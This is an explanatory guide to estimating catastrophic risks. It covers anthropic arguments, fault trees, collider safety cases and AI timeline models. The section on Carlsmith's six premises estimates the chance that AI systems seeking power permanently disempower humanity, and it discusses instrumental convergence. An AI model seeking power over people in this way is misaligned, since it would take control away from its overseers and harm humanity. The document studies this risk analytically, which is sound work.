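Olum replies that people have overlooked how much more likely they are to exist in a longer history. A total of 200 trillion people gives you 1,000 times as many chances of being born as a total of 200 billion. Your existence therefore multiplies the odds of the larger total by 1,000, and your birth rank divides them by 1,000, leaving them unchanged. The premise behind the multiplication is called the self-indication assumption.

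This cancellation is exact, but the assumption also leads to the "presumptuous philosopher" problem. As Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) describe it in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, someone who uses the assumption strongly prefers any theory of the universe with more observers. If two theories were equally well supported but one had a trillion times as many observers, that person would be almost sure that the one with more observers was true, without doing an experiment. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, show that the assumption also lowers the estimated chance that a civilisation like ours survives to spread across the universe.

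Other civilisations complicate the doomsday argument. *Apocalypse Now?* maintains that favouring populous universes does not defeat the argument once we consider how observers might be spread through space. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, ask what share of civilisations last a long time. If many did, we should expect to find ourselves in one. They give this reasoning some weight, but conclude that our prospects are better than the traditional argument suggests, at least if civilisations face few early threats.

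In *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021), Thomas avoids the self-indication assumption. He argues that if the known chance of an early end is 50%, people who know their place in history should have a 50% credence in an early end. This implies that before learning anything about who they were, they should have been almost certain of a long future. Thomas accepts this because nobody is ever in that position. He also notes that people thinking about a future disaster already know they were born before it, so learning their exact birth rank should make little or no difference.

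Another objection is that "all observers" has no clear meaning. Olum imagines that a fair coin decides whether God creates ten humans, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. Under the self-sampling assumption, one of the humans should be nearly certain that there are no chimpanzees if they could have been a chimpanzee, and should think both outcomes equally likely if they couldn't. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class does not affect the substantive conclusions if the class is large enough. *Against Self-Location* (2024) makes a broader objection, denying that there is any rationally compelling way to assign credences about which observer one is. If this is right, the doomsday argument loses its starting premise.

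The doomsday argument also has consequences that are hard to believe. In another of Olum's examples, a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would do great damage on Earth without killing everyone. People firmly resolve that if it explodes, they will colonise space and so vastly increase the future population. The argument implies that the star will probably not explode, and even that it probably has not exploded already if the light has yet to arrive. *Noonday argument* objects that reasoning which penalises theories for having more observers leads to solipsism, the belief that one is the only being in the world. These cases are strong grounds for rejecting the doomsday argument, even though its critics disagree about which premise is false.

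### Making estimates while the dispute continues

Someone estimating a risk can avoid much of the dispute by relying on evidence that would exist whether or not humans had survived. This is why telescope surveys of near-Earth objects are better evidence of asteroid risk than craters are, and Ćirković and his co-authors say that such surveys already matter more in practice. The histories of other species and other planets have the same advantage.

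When only the Earth's record is available, the observed frequency is the better main estimate, for Thomas's reasons. It is still worth repeating the calculation with survival taken for granted and reporting both results. In the eruption example, the results are 1 in 11 and 1 in 2, so a reader needs to know which one the estimator used. For natural extinction, when the model includes a chance step to science, the results differ by less than a factor of two, and the difference needs no further work. Neither view justifies multiplying every historical rate by five or ten "to be safe", because the correction depends on how deadly the event is.

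Beard and colleagues see a possible role for doomsday arguments in setting a prior. But Gott's rule and the human survival record use the same 200,000 years, so they do not count as two pieces of evidence. The birth-rank version needs more caution, because a factor of 1,000 would outweigh almost anything an estimator could learn about nuclear weapons or disease. Anyone who includes it should also publish the estimate without it, so that readers who reject the argument can still use that estimate.

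## Building an estimate from parts

When past cases give no useful base rate, a forecaster can split an event into steps, estimate each one and combine the results. Nobody has seen a full nuclear war, for example, but there have been plenty of crises and false alarms. But small mistakes about the steps, or about how they fit together, can produce a large mistake about the whole.

### Chains and fault trees

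In a chain, the event happens only if every step happens. Its probability is:

chance of step 1 × chance of step 2 if step 1 happens × chance of step 3 if steps 1 and 2 happen × ...

Six steps at 70% each give a combined probability of 12%, and six at 90% each give 53%. Two people who differ by 20 percentage points on each step can therefore differ more than fourfold on the result.

Each later probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an army will mobilise and a 50% chance that it will invade if it mobilises. The chance of an invasion is then 5%. Someone who multiplied the 10% by this overall 5% would get 0.5%, which is too low because it counts the doubt about mobilisation twice.

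Beard and colleagues describe an estimate of this kind by Martin Hellman, who considered how a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis could lead to nuclear war and multiplied the probabilities of four steps along the way. Breaking the path into steps also lets a forecaster learn from near misses. A crisis that ended peacefully adds nothing to a count of nuclear wars, but it helps show how often the early steps occur. Close passes by asteroids are useful in the same way. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, a century of records has a 67% chance of containing no impact, though it may contain several close passes.

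A chain follows only one route to the event. Engineers use fault trees to cover several. The analyst puts the failure at the top of a diagram and works backwards, asking what could cause it, then what could cause each of those causes. An "and" gate joins causes that must all occur, and an "or" gate joins causes when any one of them is enough. For two independent causes with probabilities a and b:

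"and" gate: a × b

"or" gate: 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Suppose a virus could leave a laboratory in an infected worker, with a 2% chance each year, or in contaminated waste, with a 1% chance. The "or" gate gives just under 3%. An outbreak happens only if the laboratory also fails to contain the leak, which has a 10% chance, so the "and" gate gives about 0.3%. An analyst who forgot about the waste would get 0.2%. Leaving out a route makes the total too low, and the analyst can't find the omission by checking the arithmetic.

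The tree also gives the wrong answer if its causes are connected. Suppose one laboratory in ten is badly run, with a 21% chance of a leak and a 55% chance of failing to contain it, while the others have chances of 1% and 5%. The averages are still 3% and 10%, but the average chance of an outbreak is now 1.2%, four times the tree's estimate. A Bayesian network can represent this connection because it includes a table with an event's probability for every combination of its causes. But the table requires many more numbers. An event with three possible causes needs eight, and when evidence is sparse most will be guesses.

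### The dispute over laboratory-made influenza

Even a chain of two steps can produce very different answers. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of the risk of a laboratory-caused pandemic differed from the virologist Ron Fouchier's by more than seven orders of magnitude. Both estimates concerned gain-of-function research on influenza, which gives a virus new abilities such as spreading more easily. According to Beard and colleagues, both sides multiplied the chances of the same two events, a laboratory-acquired infection and a failure of biosecurity.

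For the estimates to differ by a factor of more than ten million, at least one of these two inputs must differ by a factor of more than 3,000. Rounding, or slightly better data on one side, could not explain a difference that large.

Part of the gap could arise from how analysts adjust the historical record, since Fouchier argued that anyone using past biosecurity data must allow for rising safety standards. Suppose one analyst uses the record of many laboratories without adjustment and puts the chance of an infection at 1 in 500 per year. Another adjusts the same record for four extra precautions at a particular laboratory, each of which cuts the risk tenfold. If the precautions work independently, the chance falls to 1 in 5 million. If a single careless habit can defeat all four, the chance may hardly fall. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the analysts' treatment of safeguards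 deserves more scrutiny than the formula they share.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used a longer chain to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. Each premise's probability in the table is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The last column gives the overall probability if that row's premise were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same.

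| Premise | Probability | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
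| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The six probabilities multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40% partly because he expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone released them. On the fifth premise, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, far less than disempowering everyone.

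In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Faster AI progress alone could not justify the increase, since even certainty about the first premise would bring the total only to 7.9%. He must also have assigned a higher probability to at least one later premise, or to routes outside the chain.

Carlsmith warned readers not to rely heavily on his numbers. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. The range can be this wide without extreme probabilities at any one step, since six steps at 46% each multiply to about 1%, and six at 86% to about 40%. He also suspected that such specific visions of the future are generally wrong, and he noted that the people he discussed AI with most were heavily selected for being worried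 about it.

Several premises also assume that capable systems with many different goals would find power useful, which is a version of the instrumental convergence thesis. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of the thesis do not establish a version strong enough to support the case for existential risk. Someone persuaded by this should reconsider the third, fourth and fifth premises together. Halving the probability of each would lower the total from 5% to about 0.6%.

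### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics of long chains worry that almost anything looks unlikely if we divide it into enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, named this the "multiple-stage fallacy". Carlsmith discusses three ways it could affect his own argument.

People may fail to imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises had come true. Suppose AI turns out to be hard to control in half of all possible futures. Two premises each have a 70% chance of being true in those futures and a 10% chance in the rest, and they are independent within each group. Each premise has a 40% chance overall, so treating them as independent overall gives a 16% chance that both are true. But if the first premise is true, AI is probably hard to control, and the chance of the second rises to 62.5%. The chance that both are true is therefore 40% × 62.5%, or 25%.

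People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% cannot give a six-step chain more than 53%. If they split each step in two and again gave every part 90%, the estimate would fall to 28%, although the event would be the same. Each half-step would need about 95% to keep the estimate at 53%.

The remaining problem, as with the forgotten waste in the fault tree, is that the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For instance, a company might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this and treats the product as a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI. He suggests adding perhaps a percentage point or two.

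He answers the general objection by arguing that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. Some events do require many steps, and a bias in one method does not show that another is better. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also rewrote it in positive terms, estimating the chance that things would go well.

As Carlsmith admits, this check is weak, because he was already used to thinking with the six premises. A stronger test would randomly assign people a long or a short version, much as AI Impacts did with its answer formats. But the objection doesn't show that multiplying is wrong, because if the conditional probabilities are right and the chain covers every route, the product is right too, however many steps there are. The practical remedy is to describe, before estimating each later step, the world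 in which all the earlier ones have happened.

### Why ranges can change the answer

Using a single number for each step of an estimate can mislead, even if every number is a fair average. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) makes this point about extraterrestrial life. A common way to estimate the number of civilisations is to multiply the number of stars by a chain of factors, such as the chance that a planet has life and the chance that life becomes intelligent. Plausible values often give a large number, yet astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. This conflict is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues in 1950 where all the aliens were.

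Some people explain why we see no sign of other civilisations by supposing that civilisations destroy themselves before they can travel or communicate between the stars, which would be bad news for humanity. This explanation works only if almost none survive. If a galaxy would otherwise have a million civilisations and 99% of them destroyed themselves, 10,000 would remain.

A simplified calculation shows how using averages can produce the paradox. Suppose a star must meet nine conditions to have a civilisation, and the chance of meeting each one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20%. The average chance is 10%, so multiplying the nine averages gives one civilisation per billion stars. A galaxy with 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of its having none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

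A computer can instead draw each of the nine chances at random from its range, multiply them, and repeat the process many times. The average is still 100 civilisations, but it comes from a minority of draws with very large numbers, up to about 51,000. In half the draws the expected number is below nine. The chance of an empty galaxy is about 21%, so an empty sky would be only mildly surprising.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used the actual scientific uncertainties and found that, even before taking into account that we see no other civilisations, we should not think it unlikely that we are alone in the Milky Way, or in the observable universe. We therefore do not need to suppose that something destroys nearly every civilisation, and they conclude that the Fermi paradox gives no grounds for pessimism about humanity's survival.

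The conclusion depends on how wide the ranges are. Suppose each of the nine chances lay between 8% and 12%, so that the average was still 10%. Even if all nine were 8%, the expected number of civilisations would be about 13, and the chance of an empty galaxy would be below 1 in 600,000. Anyone who thinks biologists have a good idea how often life begins can still find the silence puzzling. Wide ranges represent ignorance honestly, but choosing them takes as much judgment as choosing single numbers.

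Ranges do not always matter. If the uncertainties in a chain are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, so adding ranges to Carlsmith's premises would not by itself change his 5%. Ranges matter when someone needs to know how far the answer could be from the average, or when the inputs rise and fall together. Multiplying all the low values together, and then all the high ones, produces too wide a range. If six independent inputs each have a 10% chance of falling below their low values, the chance that all six will is one in a million.

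### Models that extrapolate trends

Chains work well for events with distinct steps. For gradual change, researchers often build models that project trends in the inputs and calculate when those inputs will reach some level. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a history of such forecasts for AI. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's operations per second to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s.

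In her 2020 "biological anchors" report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain. She then projected how much computing developers would have, counting expected improvements in algorithms as extra computing. The total is known as effective compute. The forecast date is when this total reaches the required amount, and her median estimate was 2050.

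With this approach, large errors in the requirement have little effect on the date if growth is fast. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand shifts the date by three years if effective compute grows tenfold each year, and by ten years if it doubles each year. Errors in the growth rate can matter just as much. Davidson later built a model that used Cotra's method for the requirement and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. It gave 2040 with his original settings, but computing and algorithms advanced faster than he expected, and with newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

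The AI Futures Project, which also published the *AI 2027* scenario, uses the performance of existing AI systems in place of the brain. Its model has three stages:

- **Coding.** This stage ends with an Automated Coder, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Research.** AI becomes better at choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill the project calls research taste. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human AI researchers unnecessary.
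- **Self-improvement.** AI now improves itself without human help. Progress can keep accelerating if research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. One milestone here is AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The computer runs the model many times with different inputs, which gives a spread of dates. Some inputs come from data and the rest are guesses.

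The original version depended heavily on time horizons, a measure from the research organisation METR that describes the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they take humans. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or how quickly the trend will steepen. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two alternatives, company revenue and coding uplift, and gave the most weight to uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, so an uplift of 1 means no help at all. In a simplified version, uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate:

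months to an Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. These estimates put the required uplift about 21 months away, in May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date because the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more of the work. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project update quoted the website's result for Kokotajlo's uplift inputs as a median of October 2027, with an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his overall median had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

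All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. It was a fairly weak reason, because the same people had chosen the inputs for all three methods, and the methods fed into the same model of everything else.

Three months later the forecasts changed sharply. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

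Among the simulations that matched the new figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance that AI will match top experts before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

### Criticism of the model's form

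Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the model treats the step from superhuman AI research to expert-level performance in everything as just another research milestone. People who expect slower progress usually doubt this step. They think AI will need data from other fields that is slow to collect, and METR's evidence concerns only AI research. This is a serious objection to the 35% to 65% forecast, especially because the AI Futures Project itself called the model's translation from research ability to general ability very rough. It weakens the forecast for AI research much less. Tadepalli argues against that forecast separately, on the grounds that extra computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration.

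In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) shows how to apply new evidence to one part of a model at a time. He describes a loop in which more capable AI adds to the total research effort, which in turn makes AI more capable. In response to the METR report, he updated strongly towards earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately towards the view that the loop will then keep accelerating.

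Another criticism concerns the data. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, real work would be about five doublings behind, which would delay a forecast without changing its shape. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so real work may be on a slower trend. This criticism applies most directly to the time-horizon version of the model. Uplift measures real work, but many estimates of it come from employees' own reports, which may be too generous.

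The model is also complicated. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model as it stood in February. The one that controls whether the growth of time horizons speeds up could by itself move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa built a version with eight parameters and no time horizons. It assumes that people remain the bottleneck on whatever AI cannot yet do, so automating a fraction f of the tasks speeds up research labour by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Automating half the tasks doubles the speed, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100.

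Even with deliberately cautious assumptions, the median date for automating 99% of AI research was 2032. Kwa concluded that the larger model's results were fairly robust to simplification. But the simpler model has not been tested against past data, because AI automated too little research before 2025 to allow it.

### How to do a sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis shows how much an estimate depends on each choice behind it. For example, each row below changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs to the simplified uplift formula and leaves the other two alone.

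| Change | Months from August 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 |
| Present uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic staff | 13 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from adjusted survey results | 15 |
| Doubling time of 10 months, twice Kokotajlo's figure | 42 |
| Required uplift of 32, from the full model | 25 |

The required uplift has little effect on the forecast, although it seems the hardest input to know. Better measurements of how much AI helps engineers today would do more to narrow the forecast. The current figure, 1.04, comes from a METR study that probably understates the benefit, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

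A fuller analysis can proceed as follows.

1. Write down the event, the formula and all the inputs, along with any routes to the event that the formula leaves out.
2. Choose a low, a central and a high value for each input, with reasons, before calculating any results. The AI Futures Project forecasters tried to do this, though Lifland had seen the simplified model's results before he set his uplift inputs.
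3. Change one input at a time and rank the inputs by how far they move the answer.
4. Change several inputs together. In the uplift example, a present uplift of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months give 9 months, while 1.04 and 10 months give 89. Then draw values at random from the ranges, keeping related inputs linked.
5. Change the formula itself by merging steps, adding a route or replacing one kind of data with another. If the answer moves more than it did in the earlier steps, the choice of formula is the main uncertainty.
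6. Find the values at which a decision would change, and report them with the estimate.

METR's analysis of the simpler model shows why the fourth step is necessary. Kwa fixed one parameter at a time and drew the others at random. Slow automation alone delayed the median to 2036 only if going from automating 50% of tasks to 73% took more than a 37-fold gain in efficiency. Making software improvements much harder to find gave a date of 2034. Getting past 2036 took both changes together, which looking at either one alone would not reveal.

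These steps don't show whether the whole argument is mistaken, so the estimate needs a separate allowance for that. They can still settle some practical disputes. A government that would fund research on controlling AI even if the risk were only 1% doesn't need to choose between Carlsmith's 5% and his later 10%, because even his low inputs give about 1%. A government that would act only above 20% should look hardest at the third and fifth premises, since raising any one of the others to 100% would leave the total below 8%.

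## Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

The chance that the whole argument is mistaken matters little for most estimates. But when the estimate is a very small probability, such as one in a billion, that chance can matter more than anything in the calculation, because scientists make mistakes far more often than that.

### The correction

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for argument error, meaning a flaw in the theory, model or calculation behind an estimate. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Scientists who calculate a one in a billion chance of X have really calculated P(X|A), the chance of X if A is true. Their readers need P(X), which includes the possibility of a flaw:

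P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument looks solid, and we put the chance of a serious flaw at 1 in 1,000 and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw also at 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway is just under one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure. If the catastrophe happened, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

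The formula also applies when scientists conclude that a disaster is impossible. They have shown that P(X|A) is zero, but this doesn't change the second term of the sum.

### Why low estimates rise and high ones fall

Ord and colleagues accept, as a general point, the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower an estimate. P(X) is a weighted average of P(X|A) and P(X|not A), so it is higher than the published figure, P(X|A), only if catastrophe is more likely when the argument is flawed. But if the published figure is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. With the numbers above, a published figure of 10% would fall only to 9.99%.

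Very high estimates fall for the same reason. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander, 2010) distinguishes the confidence a model produces from the confidence a person should have after allowing for the model being wrong. In its example, an election model gives the incumbent more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, and the race would look even without it, the incumbent's chance falls to 99.95%. The challenger's chance rises from less than one in a billion to one in 2,000.

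### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three parts. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers need a theory of gravity. They also need a model, which covers the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies involved and the choice of which other planets to include. Then they have to do the calculation. If mistakes in the calculation are independent of the rest:

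P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate if the theory is) × P(calculation is correct)

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's theory of gravity is adequate for many problems, even though it is not exactly right. If the three probabilities are 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, the chance of a flaw somewhere is about 1.2%, and most of that chance comes from the model.

Each part has failed in important cases:

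- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the physics of heat conduction to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years. Nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from inside.
- **Model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics but had left out the reactions of one form of lithium. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
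- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Varying the inputs would not have exposed any of these mistakes. Castle Bravo is the most worrying case because its designers were experts in a hard science and knew the stakes were high.

### What error rates can show

To find out how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues looked at errors in other kinds of work.

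| Evidence | Error rate | What it can show about a risk report |
|---|---|---|
| Retractions of biomedical papers | 0.006%, or an estimated 0.1% to 1% if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones | How often serious flaws come to light |
| Doses of medicine in hospitals | 1% to 2% | How often people slip in simple arithmetic when lives depend on it |
| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | 11% | That small slips, mostly in rounding and copying, survive peer review |
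| Spreadsheets in everyday use | About 88% | That long calculations rarely stay free of errors |

They concluded that 1 in 1,000 was a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in one simple calculation, but was probably too low for the chance of a flaw in the argument.

Newer retraction figures are higher. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) found that journals and conferences had retracted 0.12% of the papers they published in 2021, and that the rate had doubled about every 5.6 years since 1992. These figures are hard to apply to risk reports. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and retraction rates differ a hundredfold between publishers, according to a researcher quoted by Library Learning Space. Retractions also include fraud, so the rate could overstate the chance of an honest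 mistake, although many honest mistakes never lead to a retraction. Ord and colleagues cite a study in which 62% of retractions were for honest errors, while Venturini and colleagues cite research that attributes most biomedical retractions to misconduct.

Checking papers directly gives much higher rates. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used an AI checker on 2,500 published AI papers. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. Depending on where the papers appeared, 24% to 36% had at least one mistake that might be substantive. People examined 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 83%, but the checker found only 60% of the errors the researchers planted in other papers. "Substantive" included mistakes that might only confuse a reader, so we can't treat 24% to 36% as the share of papers whose conclusions are wrong.

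Peer review offers limited protection. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and still recommended acceptance. AI reviewers can help, especially in combination. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. For each of the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. AI reviewers may also fail to notice when a risk report leaves out a route to disaster.

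None of these rates comes from risk reports. For a long, technical report with a single line of argument, a flaw rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 seems defensible, and anything much lower needs a reason. However, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) argues that confidence in a safety argument cannot be reduced to one measurement and should take account of remaining doubts.

### An earlier collider

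The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven smashes gold nuclei together. Before it opened, some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. The physicists Dar, De Rujula and Heinz argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions naturally, and that if those collisions produced dangerous strangelets, we would see more exploding stars. They put the risk below 2 in a billion per year.

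Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this argument. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the published limit.

A second team, commissioned by Brookhaven, relied on the Moon's survival. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, looked for ways both arguments could fail. The second team's limits assumed that collisions involving iron were a good substitute for RHIC's gold-gold collisions. If only the heaviest nuclei produced strangelets, the Moon's survival gave no useful limit. Kent argued more generally that anyone who claims a limit of one in a billion must be equally confident of every assumption behind it.

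Tegmark and Bostrom later objected that the safety case had ignored the effect of observing only surviving planets. Ord and colleagues call this a demonstrated flaw that went unnoticed for five years while RHIC was running. If Thomas is right that survival counts as evidence, this omission was not a flaw. The unsupported assumption about iron and gold is a better example of a flaw in the safety case.

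### The Large Hadron Collider

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN started up near Geneva in 2008, would create a small black hole that would swallow the Earth. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how the reassurances changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might. In 2003 a CERN group answered that any black holes would evaporate through Hawking radiation, but in 2004 a pioneer of that theory questioned it.

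CERN then commissioned further work. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave a series of arguments, each meant to hold even if the earlier ones failed.

- **Decay.** Black holes this small should vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Apart from Hawking's theory, quantum mechanics implies that a heavy object will decay unless a conservation law prevents it.
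- **Electric charge.** If black holes were stable, cosmic rays would have been making them for billions of years. CERN's chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, said that nature had already run the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth. Charged black holes would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, and both are still here.
- **Slow growth.** A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it would pass through the Earth, while one made in the LHC might stay. Its growth would depend on the distance below which extra dimensions of space make gravity stronger. If that distance is under about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer to grow dangerous than the solar system has left.
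- **Dense stars.** If the distance is over about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, which are dense enough to stop them. Astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

The last two layers overlap between 1.5 and 20 nanometres, so together they cover every distance. Where Giddings and Mangano were unsure, they assumed the worst case, such as the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star.

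### How independent the arguments were

Extra arguments help most when they cannot all fail for the same reason. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a single mistake that would ruin both, that shared mistake accounts for nearly all of the remaining doubt.

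In the LHC case, some of the connections make the argument stronger. A dangerous black hole would have to lose its charge without decaying, although both processes rest on similar quantum principles. If physicists are wrong about both, the black holes stay charged, and the survival of the Earth and Sun is good evidence that they are harmless. Similarly, if black holes grow faster than Giddings and Mangano calculated, the Earth is in more danger, but white dwarfs should also have been destroyed sooner.

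A mistake about whether white dwarfs stop black holes would matter more, because the safety case depends on it for some kinds of extra dimension. Neutron stars provide a backup argument, but according to the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, it relied on properties of cosmic rays and neutrinos that still needed confirmation. The committee added that the white-dwarf argument would need more work before it could cover much more powerful colliders. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) examined the question for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's energy.

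The arguments were more independent of one another than the people who made them were. All five members of CERN's safety group, including Mangano, came from CERN's theory division. Johnson also quotes John Ellis, another member, calling the conclusion of such reviews "foregone". Colleagues who expect the same answer are less likely to notice a mistake, though this doesn't mean that they were wrong.

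### What risk remained

CERN published no probability. Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, but it was the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived if dangerous black holes were possible. It measures how strong the evidence is if the model is right, and a one in a million chance that the model is wrong would matter far more.

Ord and colleagues worked out how small the remaining risk would have to be to meet a given standard, but did not estimate the risk itself. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and 6.5 billion people were at risk, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the argument were only 1 in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

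The layers supply some of that argument, because a flaw in one leaves the others intact. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the white-dwarf calculation is wrong. A disaster would also require the LHC to be able to make black holes (say 1 in 10), and the black holes to fail to decay (1 in 1,000), lose their charge anyway (1 in 10) and grow quickly (1 in 10). Multiplying these invented figures gives 1 in 100 million, well within the limit. But if there were a one in a million chance that physicists had misunderstood gravity in a way that defeated every layer and made the black holes dangerous, that risk would be a hundred times larger than the calculated one. Most of the remaining doubt is about mistakes of this kind, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

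The LHC's years of operation since then are only weak evidence that it is safe, because in some of the scenarios a black hole would take tens of thousands of years to grow.

### Two further objections

P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is the hardest number to justify, and the corrected figure depends on it almost completely. The table keeps the published figure at 1 in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

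| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

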